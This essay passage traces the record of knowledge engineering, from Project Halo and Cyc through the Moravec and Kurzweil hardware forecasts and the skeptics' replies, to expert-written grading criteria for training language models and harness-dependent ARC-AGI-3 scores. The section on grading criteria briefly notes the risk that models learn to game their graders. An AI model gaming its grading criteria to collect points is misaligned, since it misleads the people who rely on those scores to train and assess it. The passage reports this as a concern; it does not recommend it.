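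A tool tested in *Deriving Expectations to Guide Knowledge Base Creation* (Kim and Gil, 1999) also cut the time needed to enter knowledge by 30 percent in preliminary tests. It worked out how the parts of a knowledge base depended on one another and looked for missing pieces. Combined with a 15 percent saving from reuse, that would reduce Halo's cost to about $6,000 a page and the library's to about $18 billion.

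### Letting scientists enter the knowledge

The pilot's failures suggested that chemists should encode the chemistry themselves. SRI had used chemists from the start and scored highest, and the other teams conceded that they would do the same if they repeated the exercise. The Texas members of SRI's team compared the situation to early programming, when few people could write programs because programmers had to understand the computer's inner workings. Languages such as Fortran let scientists write their own programs, and the Texas members expected scientists to be just as willing to write down their knowledge once they had a suitable language.

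Vulcan funded the next phase from 2004 to find out. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes the resulting system, AURA, which SRI, the University of Texas and Boeing built for physics, chemistry and biology. After 20 hours of training, people with at least a graduate degree in one of these subjects entered about 60 pages of a textbook. After four hours of training, other people with at least a high-school education in the subject asked questions in a simplified form of English, so the questions no longer had to be translated by hand as they had been in the pilot.

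AURA's users drew diagrams instead of writing logic. A biologist would draw a typical cell as linked boxes for the nucleus, the chromosomes inside it and the membrane, and the program treated the diagram as a description of every such cell. It also filled in details the expert had left out. If a chemist indicated that two water molecules in a diagram were the same one, the program inferred that their hydrogen and hydroxide ions were the same too. Logic alone did not justify these inferences, and they could be wrong, but the builders report that they rarely were and that experts had far less to specify.

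Even with the simpler interface, knowledge engineers still wrote the library of general concepts, such as "attach" and "physical object", from which the scientists started. AURA's builders also aimed to cover only part of the exam. They found that the four most common types of knowledge (concepts, equations, diagrams and tables) contributed to about half the AP questions. The module for diagrams was still missing in 2010. Gunning and colleagues call their results a substantial advance on the pilot, because the system covered three subjects and people without training in AI could use it. But they still describe entering knowledge as skilled work, and AURA's scientists had much more to learn than the pathologists who used ripple-down rules.

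The team decided against having a program read the textbooks because they did not expect any automatic method of the time to capture the material in enough detail for the exam, particularly the calculations and diagrams.

### Years of upkeep

The Halo pilot could not measure maintenance, because it froze each knowledge base after four months. Introductory chemistry changes slowly, so its upkeep might be cheaper than XCON's, but the Garvan Institute's thyroid rules needed constant correction even though their subject hardly changed either. If a tenth of an encoded textbook had to be redone each year, ten years of upkeep would cost as much as the original encoding. A growing knowledge base also has to add each new subject without breaking the old ones. When the pilot ended, Cycorp had not shown that it could merge its new chemistry knowledge back into the main Cyc knowledge base.

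## How skeptics of hardware-driven forecasts used the record, and the replies

Paul Allen paid for Project Halo, which involved writing down knowledge by hand, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves managed it for several years as Vulcan's director of knowledge systems. In their 2011 MIT Technology Review essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machine intelligence to transform human life beyond recognition by 2045. They thought faster computers would not supply the necessary software, and they cited the brittleness of existing AI programs. Whether their experience with Halo is evidence against Kurzweil depends on what he and the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted.

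### How much computing a mind needs

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) assumed that a human nervous system has about 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second. He estimated that this made it about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories. He proposed closing the gap by wiring together a million cheap processors. A million dollars bought about a thousand of them in 1976, and he expected prices to fall a thousandfold in ten years.

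Moravec compared AI to early aviation. People who tried to fly with weak engines had to work very hard on the shape of the wing, but with a strong enough engine almost anything flies, and its builders can improve the wing afterwards. He thought AI researchers were struggling to find efficient methods because they lacked the computing power to try inefficient ones.

He replaced the estimate with a more careful one in *Mind Children* (1988), and revised it again ten years later. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, worked it out from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye:

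1. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image.
2. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so a computer would need a billion instructions a second to match it. That is 1,000 MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions a second.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so it is worth about 100 million MIPS.

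Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest step, because the rest of the brain may not work like a retina. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg instead counted the signals passing between groups of cells in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, that difference moves the forecast date by only about ten years.

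Moravec also checked his figure against chess. IBM's Deep Blue played at a speed worth about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain, and he found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the check is weak.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations a second. A $2,000 computer with special chips could do about 2 billion in 1997. The gap is a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings. He assumed one doubling a year, which led him to 2020. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) halved the requirement and kept the date.

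| Forecast | Operations per second for a human mind | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 1 trillion | $1 million of hardware by about 1986 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion | a $10 million supercomputer before 2010, a $1,000 computer by 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 trillion | home computers before 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 20,000 trillion | a $1,000 computer by about 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10,000 trillion | a $1,000 computer by about 2020, human-level AI by 2029, the singularity in 2045 |

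Most of these dates are for hardware, and both men allowed extra time for the software. Kurzweil expected scientists to scan the brain and model its workings in software by the mid-2020s, which is why his date for human-level AI comes nine years after his date for the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec wrote that robot brains running at 100 trillion instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, about two decades after he expected home computers to reach that speed.

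Readers have often confused the date when hardware would be powerful enough with the date when AI would arrive. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, has Moravec predicting in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. That date seems to come from a sentence in *Mind Children* about a supercomputer with enough power. Such a computer arrived early. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reports that Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintoshes in 2004 for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second.

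The $1,000 forecast was also close. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, performs roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, though these are only loosely comparable with Moravec's instructions. So skeptics have little reason to dispute the hardware half of these forecasts.

### The skeptics' premises

The argument from expert systems against hardware-driven forecasts has four premises and a conclusion:

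1. Machine intelligence needs suitable software as well as enough computing power.
2. In expert systems, people wrote the knowledge into the software by hand. The work was slow, the upkeep was expensive, and the results were brittle.
3. Computers improved enormously over the same decades without curing these problems.
4. People will have to write the software of future AI by hand too.
5. Therefore, the growth of computing power is a poor guide to when machine intelligence will arrive.

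Nobody in the dispute denied premise 1. The earlier history of MYCIN, XCON, Cyc and Halo supports premise 2, with some exceptions, such as the ripple-down rules that pathologists could add in minutes. The replies to the skeptics are mostly objections to premises 3 and 4.

No single skeptic set out the argument in this form, and many who made the software-bottleneck objection did not mention expert systems. John McCarthy raised it before the expert-systems industry existed. His *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) doubts that existing AI ideas would produce human-level intelligence even on a machine a billion times faster, a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. McCarthy also thought that good enough programs could reach human level on 1976 computers, although the quickest route might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. Fred Brooks's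 *No Silver Bullet* (1986) and Jaron Lanier's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) base their arguments on software in general. Kurzweil answered Lanier in *One Half of an Argument* (2001).

Allen and Greaves drew more directly on the record. They wrote that a chess program cannot use its skill in other games, and that the best medical diagnosis programs contain detailed knowledge of the body but can't work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. They also judged that Cycorp had met with only limited success in trying to enter general knowledge before specialist knowledge. Their essay therefore cited Cyc and programs of the expert-system kind, but not the history of costs and upkeep at companies like Digital.

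According to *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, they thought the software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way of duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They used the brittle programs only as a reason to doubt that engineers could succeed by the last route. Most of their essay is about why brain science will be slow. It describes a "complexity brake", in which the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress.

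Allen and Greaves also used a flying analogy, but drew a different lesson from it than Moravec did. They argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also have to know how the parts work together. Moravec's airplane builders needed a machine that stayed in the air, not a simulation of a bird, and they could find out what worked by trial and error. If AI is like building an airplane, it does not require a detailed understanding of the brain, and the success or failure of engineering methods matters much more than Allen and Greaves's essay suggests.

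In a forum thread about the essay, *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, one commenter suspected that human-level AI would not be far off by the time a program could make the inference about the tightrope walker. If so, brittleness is one of the last problems to go away, and its persistence in 2011 was weak evidence of how much work remained.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

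Moravec replies to premise 3 that AI researchers did not get faster computers between 1960 and 1990, because the price of computing and the money behind each program both fell rapidly. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) describes them using $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, million-dollar machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. All of these ran at about 1 MIPS, which he compares to the brainpower of an insect. The power available to a single program started to grow only after 1990, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

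XCON ran more slowly after Digital moved it to a newer VAX in 1980. Anyone who saw its troubles in the 1980s as a failure to benefit from better hardware would have been wrong to assume the newer machine was better for running XCON.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted Moravec's account in the same 1998 commentary as Sandberg. If the speed of the typical researcher's computer set the pace, Hanson asked, why not dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest? Moravec replied that giving the equipment of 99 percent of AI laboratories to the other 1 percent would gain about seven years, but that the political fallout would cost the field most of its funding. He added that the parallel machines a few laboratories had were also disappointing. On one with 4,096 processors, his robot program never got more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop workstation already gave him 20.

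He then built a small model. Suppose human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a baseline workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and power per dollar doubles every year:

- With 1,000 researchers on baseline workstations, AI arrives in year 20.
- With 125 researchers who each have eight times the computing power, it could arrive in year 17.
- With ten researchers on supercomputers, the hardware is ready in year 14.

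He did not believe the last case, because ten people could not do enough trial and error in the time. Hanson pointed out that the model needed a term for how many experiments the work takes and how the number of researchers affects them. Under the model without one, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec had conceded that finding the programs takes people and time, and his forecasts assume that this work will keep up with the machines.

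McCarthy had suggested a more direct test in 1976. If computers lacked only speed, a slow one should still give the right answer, only later. By Moravec's own estimates, a PDP-10 could fully process a large image in about 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and a newer model could do it in about nine hours. McCarthy's point was that anyone with a brute-force solution to vision should therefore have been able to demonstrate it overnight.

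Expert systems clearly fail McCarthy's test, because their answers were wrong rather than late. For instance, the running time of SRI's Halo system did not affect its score.

Programs that learn from data are much harder to test this way. Moravec mentions that he sometimes ran learning programs on a few dozen workstations for weeks over the holidays. If he used thirty 20-MIPS machines for three weeks, a 1-MIPS VAX would need 1,800 weeks, or about 35 years, to do the same work. Most learning experiments also need many runs before the programmer gets anything right, so a researcher in 1985 could not have found out whether such a method worked just by letting the program run longer.

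Moravec's argument can explain the failures of the 1980s, but it is much less help with Cyc, which continued for more than thirty years after the date he gives for the end of the stall. Its builders had machines thousands of times faster than the ones they started with, and they still had to enter the knowledge by hand. Moravec was also more confident about the need for computing power in perception than in reasoning. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he calls the idea that hardware is already sufficient "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second, but allows that it can seem plausible for reasoning, which is what expert systems did.

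### Fields that were short of knowledge

Hanson also objected in 1998 to Moravec's examples. Moravec had described how vision programs could track a white line at 1 MIPS and follow a road at 100, and how speech recognition and chess had improved with faster machines. Hanson replied that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they expected computing power to limit progress there. They instead chose fields where they thought the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, and explained the slow progress by the huge amount of knowledge that people had to encode. If they were right, there was no particular reason to expect faster computers to improve programs in those fields.

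This is a good objection, since it is a mistake to use chess to predict progress in medical diagnosis. Moravec answered that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He thought most human skill is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the acquisition of that knowledge. Moravec said that other bottlenecks could appear in extreme cases, but that computing power was what limited the rate of progress for the moment. He expected a commercial robot industry to pay for the experiments and data gathering.

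Moravec gave a better answer in his own paper. The best programs for 1-MIPS computers were carefully crafted by hand, because those computers could run nothing more elaborate. By 100 MIPS, a program could weigh many hypotheses with many adjustable parameters, which learning programs set better than overworked programmers did. Programs that read printed text had gone through this change. At the end of the 1980s, on 10-MIPS computers, they relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, the programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones in 1998 learned entirely from data.

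A field that lacks knowledge can therefore become one that lacks computing power. In the bakery example, a learning program with records of thirty loaves and a slow computer could find nothing as good as the baker's four rules. With a million records that include the flour, and a computer able to process them, the program could discover the exception for rye without anyone having thought of it. The knowledge is still necessary, but the baker no longer has to supply it in an interview. The bakery still has to collect the records, and for many subjects nobody had done so by 1998.

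### Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil had answered the software objection in 2005, under the heading "The Criticism from Software". One of his examples was speech recognition, his own former business. In 1985, a $5,000 program recognised about 1,000 words if the speaker paused between them. By 2000, a $50 program recognised about 100,000 words in continuous speech. He also argued that people would not have to specify a mind line by line, because programs modelled on the brain would organise themselves by learning, as the brain does.

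Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen did not seem to have read the book. He cited an example of progress in software from a report to the US president. In 1988, a certain production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the best computer and method. By 2003 it took about a minute, a 43-million-fold speedup. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

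This shows that software can improve, but it is weak evidence about common sense. A written production-planning problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so a better algorithm only has to find the answer faster. Expert systems, however, lacked the information they needed to give correct answers.

Kurzweil's argument from the genome is more relevant. Allen and Greaves had written that evolution precisely shaped each brain structure for a particular function, so scientists would have to understand the structures one by one. Kurzweil replied that the genome is too small to contain so many separate designs. He estimated that about 25 million bytes describe the brain once repetition is removed, and argued that the rest of the brain's complexity has to come from repeating a limited number of patterns and from learning. The science writer Matt Ridley wrote in a newspaper column that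 he found this persuasive.

Kurzweil's calculation gives a rough idea of how much information the brain's design contains, but not of how hard that design is to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at those 25 million bytes, and a short program can be as hard to discover as a long one. The calculation does make it doubtful that intelligence depends on a vast collection of built-in facts, though people learn a great many. If each of Cyc's 30 million assertions takes up only 20 bytes, together they fill 600 million bytes, 24 times Kurzweil's figure for the brain.

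Kurzweil made a related point about Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Allen had called its knowledge brittle and confined to its domain. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil stressed that Watson had extracted its knowledge from about 200 million pages of text, including Wikipedia, rather than having engineers type it in. Watson was still narrow and had many hand-built parts. But Lenat had hoped since 1985 for a program that could acquire broad knowledge from text, and Watson did so to a useful extent without first getting common sense from Cyc.

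### Sutton on hand-coded knowledge

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, used the record against the skeptics in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over seventy years of AI, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods based on human knowledge by a large margin. He described the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers build their own understanding of the subject into a program. This pleases them and improves the program at once. Later the gains level off, and the breakthrough comes from search or learning on a much larger scale.

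Sutton's main examples were not expert systems, but they fit the first half of his account closely. Adding knowledge about chemistry improved DENDRAL immediately, and Feigenbaum concluded that a program's power came from its knowledge. Expert systems fit the second half much less clearly. No learning program took over XCON's job at Digital, and pathologists still use ripple-down rules because the rules do the job cheaply. Sutton's lesson concerns which methods eventually perform best on hard, open-ended problems, rather than which systems a company should buy in the near term.

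The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that successful learning systems also contain much human design. For instance, people structured image-recognition networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton can accept this, since building in one general fact about images takes far less labour than listing the properties of every object.

The skeptic's better answer to Sutton is that somebody had to invent the general methods. This is still a software bottleneck, but a researcher has to invent a learning method only once, whereas a knowledge engineer's work on expert systems grows with the number of subjects they cover. Moravec would add that cheap computing speeds up invention too, because researchers can try more ideas.

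### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the lesson of Cyc

Late in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for several weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. The answer depends partly on whether intelligence takes a great mass of content or a few deep insights into how to build a mind. Many people and organisations accumulate content over a long time, so no project is likely to get far ahead that way, but one project might find the insights first.

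Hanson defended the importance of content in *I Heart CYC*. Yudkowsky had praised EURISKO, Lenat's earlier program, as perhaps the most impressive self-improving AI so far. Hanson replied that anyone who admired EURISKO should take seriously Lenat's conclusion from it that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He granted that many of Cyc's particular choices could be criticised, but he thought its builders had created a spectacularly large and integrated knowledge base. He expected serious AI projects to import its contents even if they used a different design.

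Yudkowsky thought Cyc's entries were not real knowledge, because the program linked names to other names without the abilities that connect a person's words to the world. In his earlier essay *Artificial Addition* (2007), he imagines people who do not understand arithmetic and try to build a calculator by entering one sum after another, such as "seven plus six is thirteen". Some of them think the machine needs more sums, when it needs somebody to understand addition and write a short program that covers every case.

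Yudkowsky's parable works for addition because a short rule generates all the sums, but common sense may have no such rule. No formula implies that rye dough rises poorly or that patients sometimes lie, so a program has to get such facts from somewhere. His criticism does apply well to the program that concluded that gravity had drowned, which had the right words but almost no information about what they meant.

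Cyc's record does not settle the dispute, because its limited results are consistent with both men's views. If intelligence needs a mass of content, a few million assertions may have been too few, and if it needs an insight that Cyc's builders did not have, no number would have been enough. Hanson's expectation that others would import Cyc's knowledge is a better test, and the result counts against him, since Lenat and Marcus were still proposing to connect Cyc to language models in 2023.

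That failed expectation is evidence against Cyc as a source of content, but it doesn't show that content is unimportant. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much a mind has to know, which is a separate question from whether people have to write that knowledge down. A program that learned this knowledge on its own might confirm Hanson's belief that content matters while making Lenat's method unnecessary.

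### How much the failures should change anyone's mind

Digital ran XCON on VAX computers, which in the early 1980s cost about $100,000 each and delivered about 1 MIPS. By Moravec's 1998 estimate, that is a thousandth of the computing power of a retina and a hundred-millionth of that of a brain. Enough VAXes to match a brain would have cost $10 trillion, more than three times the annual output of the United States in 1980. Japan's parallel inference machines reached 100 million inferences a second. At perhaps 300 instructions per inference, that is about a three-thousandth of Moravec's figure for the brain.

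Someone who believed Moravec's estimate in 1985 would have expected every AI program of the decade to fall far short of a human mind, whatever its method, so the failure of expert systems to become generally intelligent would hardly have surprised them. This holds even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

The effect of such evidence can be worked out with Bayes' rule. For competing views $H_1, H_2, \ldots$ and an observation $F$, the probability of $H_i$ after seeing $F$ is

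$$P(H_i \mid F) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(F \mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(F \mid H_j)}$$

Suppose someone in 1980 considers three views about how general machine intelligence will come about. The observation $F$ is that expert systems remain narrow, brittle and expensive to maintain for the next twenty years. The numbers are only illustrative.

| View | Probability in 1980 | Chance of $F$ if the view is true | Probability after $F$ |
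|---|---|---|---|
| Faster rule machines will suffice | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| Learning will work once computing is large enough | 40% | 90% | 47% |
| Nothing will work until people understand how to program intelligence | 40% | 95% | 50% |

The failures lower the probability of the faster-rule-machines view from one in five to less than one in thirty. The failures were expected under both of the other views, so they barely affect the choice between those two. The two views start with equal probability and end at 47 and 50 percent.

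More failures of the same kind do little to distinguish the last two views. If MYCIN, XCON, the Fifth Generation project, Cyc and Halo were five independent observations with these chances, the odds between those views would move only from even to about 1.3 to 1 in favour of the skeptic. They weren't independent, since all five relied on people writing rules or facts by hand.

Evidence about learning programs is much more informative. Suppose the same person sees programs for speech and printed text improve steadily through the 1990s as computers get faster. If that had an 80 percent chance under the learning view and a 40 percent chance under the others, the probability of the learning view rises from 47 to 64 percent. Hanson could object that researchers had always expected computing power to help in those fields, so a skeptic would have predicted the improvement too. If the chance under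 the other views was 70 percent instead of 40, the probability of the learning view rises only to 51 percent.

A skeptic can also fairly complain that Moravec's position could not be refuted for a very long time, because he could attribute any failure to a lack of power until computers reached his figure. But he forecast that cheap enough hardware would exist in the 2020s, and a continued failure of learning programs after that would count heavily against him.

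The skeptics' case therefore depends on premise 4, that people will have to write future AI software by hand. The cost of Halo's textbook pages and the 80 minutes that Cyc's builders spent on a rule are direct evidence of how long machine intelligence will take only if that premise holds; otherwise they are evidence about one method. Allen and Greaves argued for something close to this premise when they wrote that the software would require a prior scientific understanding of human cognition. But Deep Blue's builders did not need to understand how Kasparov thought, and the researchers who trained speech recognisers on recordings did not need a full account of how people hear. Allen and Greaves could reply in 2011 that chess and speech were narrow tasks, and that nobody had yet trained a program to do a wide range of things.

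## Language models: which of the three problems went away

Language models test premise 4 directly, because nobody enters their knowledge by hand. People write the training programs and choose the training text, but no knowledge engineer types in rules about bread, infections or circuit boards. If entering knowledge by hand caused the problems of expert systems, language models should not have them.

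### From interviews to text

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for each word that might come next. The training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over an enormous collection of text.

Suppose a passage begins "Don't worry if your rye loaf turns out". Before training, the model spreads its probabilities for the next word over thousands of words. After training on many pages about baking, it gives "dense" a high probability. The people who wrote those pages were explaining bread to one another, and their explanations replace the interviews with experts used to build expert systems. A larger model trained on more text picks up more of this knowledge.

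Lenat warned that writers leave out the most obvious facts, such as that people have to be awake to eat. Training a model to predict text gets around part of this problem. Few books state the fact, but characters in stories wake up before breakfast, and a model that hasn't learned this pattern will predict the next word badly. The method still works only for facts that leave some trace in what people write.

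The Winograd schema challenge, a test from the early 2010s, was meant to detect common sense. A typical question asks what "it" refers to in "The loaf did not fit in the tin because it was too big." The answer is the loaf, but it changes to the tin if "small" replaces "big". The grammar is the same either way, so a program apparently has to know something about fitting things into containers. By 2023 Gary Marcus and other specialists in common sense had published a paper on the "defeat" of the challenge.

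Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) report in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that programs did well on the test without the explicit common sense its designers had in mind. They treat this as a flaw in the test, because a measure becomes less informative once people aim at it. That is a fair warning about any single score, but the result still counts against the older claim that a program could not resolve such sentences until somebody had written down how loaves and tins behave.

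### What remains of Cyc's purpose

Chaudhri and colleagues wrote their proposal after a workshop of more than 50 researchers on what kind of shared knowledge base AI still needs. They return to Lenat's 1995 question of how far users would get with something simpler than Cyc that lacked common sense. They don't consider it settled, but they list several of Cyc's original uses where other methods have made great progress: searching for information, linking separate databases, correcting spelling and grammar, translating, and understanding language and speech. They attribute much of this progress to neural networks, automated agents and knowledge graphs, which are databases of relationships between things such as people and places.

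They still want knowledge that people can inspect and verify. A language model's knowledge is implicit in its parameters, and it is hard to guarantee when the model will use it. They give two examples of the problems this causes. Household and factory robots need everyday knowledge for planning, and each project has to build its own collection of it. Programs that look for false claims need a trusted source to check those claims against, and without one they depend heavily on human experts.

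They propose an open collection of knowledge modules that engineers could install as easily as a code package. Each piece of knowledge would come with its source and the context in which it is true. Hand-checked knowledge would have a smaller role than Lenat planned, since a program would use it to supplement and check what it had learned elsewhere.

Many of the people making this proposal have spent their careers on knowledge bases. One of their examples is already dated. They cite a 2023 study of ChatGPT to argue that people easily beat chatbots at basic arithmetic, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. Their income tax example is stronger, because even if a model's tax calculations are usually right, a taxpayer may need to show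 which rule produced the figure.

### Specialists back on the payroll

Initial training on text does not teach a model everything that AI companies want it to learn, so they afterward use examples written by people and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training program strengthens whatever scored well. Scoring is often easy for software, because a computer can run the code and check the result. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write scoring criteria.

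凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes how this works. A writer called Katya joined several hundred people working for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI laboratories. They wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

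The pay suggests that this labour is scarce. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, while the average AI trainer across the industry earns $31. Mercor's chief executive says demand is three to four times what the company can supply, though he has an interest in saying so. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, relaying a Bloomberg report, reports that recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour.

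Mercor claims to pay out more than $4 million a day, at an average of $111 an hour. That is about 36,000 hours of work a day, or roughly 6,500 person-years annually. At that rate, the company's experts work as many hours in four months as Cyc's builders did in nearly four decades. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that customers paid Mercor $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 70 percent more than in all of 2025.

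AI companies also buy practice environments, simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and gets a score. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that a replica of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain, in *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, draw on interviews with 18 people in the industry and describe strong growth in tasks based on office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets. They also cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments within a year.

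So people are once again writing down what specialists know, on a larger scale than in the 1980s. But faster computers now make this work more valuable, which they hardly did for Cyc. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the computing cost of one practice task. If a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens (pieces of words) each, at $15 per million tokens, the task costs $480 per training run. Reusing it in five runs brings the total to $2,400, which would pay for about 22 hours of a Mercor expert's time, so spending only a few dollars on writing the task would make little sense. Mechanize is in this business and benefits from the conclusion, but the arithmetic helps explain why laboratories spend more on experts as they buy more computing power.

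### Grading criteria compared with rules

Suppose a baker earns $100 an hour writing training material. She invents a question from a customer whose rye loaf is dense and whose yeast is a week past its date, and who wants to know whether to buy new yeast. She then writes criteria for the answer:

- 4 points if it explains that rye dough rises less than wheat dough
- 3 points if it suggests testing the yeast in warm water
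- 3 points if it avoids stating that the yeast must be stale

Her criteria contain much the same knowledge as the exception for rye in the ripple-down rules, but they are used differently. An expert system would apply the exception to every rye loaf for as long as the bakery used the program. The criteria are used only to score answers during training, and afterwards they remain only as a change in the model's numbers.

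Checking has also changed. In MYCIN, a wrong rule gave wrong advice, and specialists checked the advice on new cases. Flaws in grading criteria can be less obvious, because training rewards anything that earns points. If most of the baker's questions concern rye, a model might learn to bring up rye whenever a loaf is dense. Barber and Denain found that people in the industry worry most about models that game their graders, and that it is hard to maintain quality as the number of task writers grows. Working conditions can make this harder. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contract on which the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task while the workforce tripled.

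The most important difference is how far the work generalises. A rule about rye covers only rye, but training on criteria written for one question should improve a model's answers to many others, because the model already knows a great deal from text and the training mostly affects how it uses that knowledge. LIMA supports this by showing that a language model trained further on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples performed about as well as models trained on tens of thousands of crowdsourced ones. The hundreds of website replicas suggest that generalisation has limits, since a model that learned everything from one shopping site would not need many more.

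Laboratories also use experts' time much as Digital did. McDermott found that Digital's experts recalled what they knew when they saw XCON make a mistake. Mercor's experts write cases hard enough to make a model fail and then correct its answer. Such cases are getting scarcer. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician quoted in Dagens PS, writes problems that he is sure no model will solve for two years, gives them to the latest ChatGPT, and gets the answer in half an hour.

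### The interview returns

The closest parallel with the 1980s is *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026), which pairs an expert with a knowledge engineer to produce training examples that include the expert's reasoning as well as the conclusion. Experts who write alone tend to skip steps that seem obvious to them, so the knowledge engineer questions the expert aloud. Zou and Xu use the job title from the expert-systems era and discuss that era's interviewing methods. They emphasize that the earlier interviews had to produce if-then rules, while theirs produce ordinary language that a model can learn from directly.

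They also criticize training work based on criteria, because the people who design the instructions often lack judgement in the subject. In one example, annotators had to describe fictional characters using 20 to 30 fixed labels, such as "scheming". In another, they had to fit a chapter outline into 350 characters. Project Halo had a similar problem when engineers who were not chemists encoded the chemistry.

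Zou and Xu tested their method on fiction writing. They compared 20 samples from dialogues with 20 that the same expert had written alone. Three language models rated the samples without being told which were which. The dialogue samples averaged 4.80 for natural reasoning, and the solo samples averaged 1.30. The solo samples packed in significantly more information, and the differences in completeness were too small to be reliable.

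This is weak evidence that the method makes better training data. The two authors were the expert and the interviewer, and a transcript of someone thinking aloud will read more like live reasoning than an essay does. The ratings also measure the text, not the performance of a model trained on it. Still, the claimed output of 10 to 20 usable samples an hour is far above the few rules a day produced in the 1980s, mainly because nobody has to translate the conversation into a formal language or check how each sample interacts with thousands of others.

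### Brittleness on unfamiliar games

A test of brittleness needs cases that the builders did not foresee. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching the results. People can solve all of the games.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the games that ARC Prize keeps for testing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With different software connecting it to the games, the model scored 99.9 percent and used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than programs even after programs began to finish the games.

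The two scores differ because the software around the model, called a harness, preserves different information between moves. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. OpenAI's own features preserve the model's internal reasoning and condense long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
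|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored higher with OpenAI's features and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

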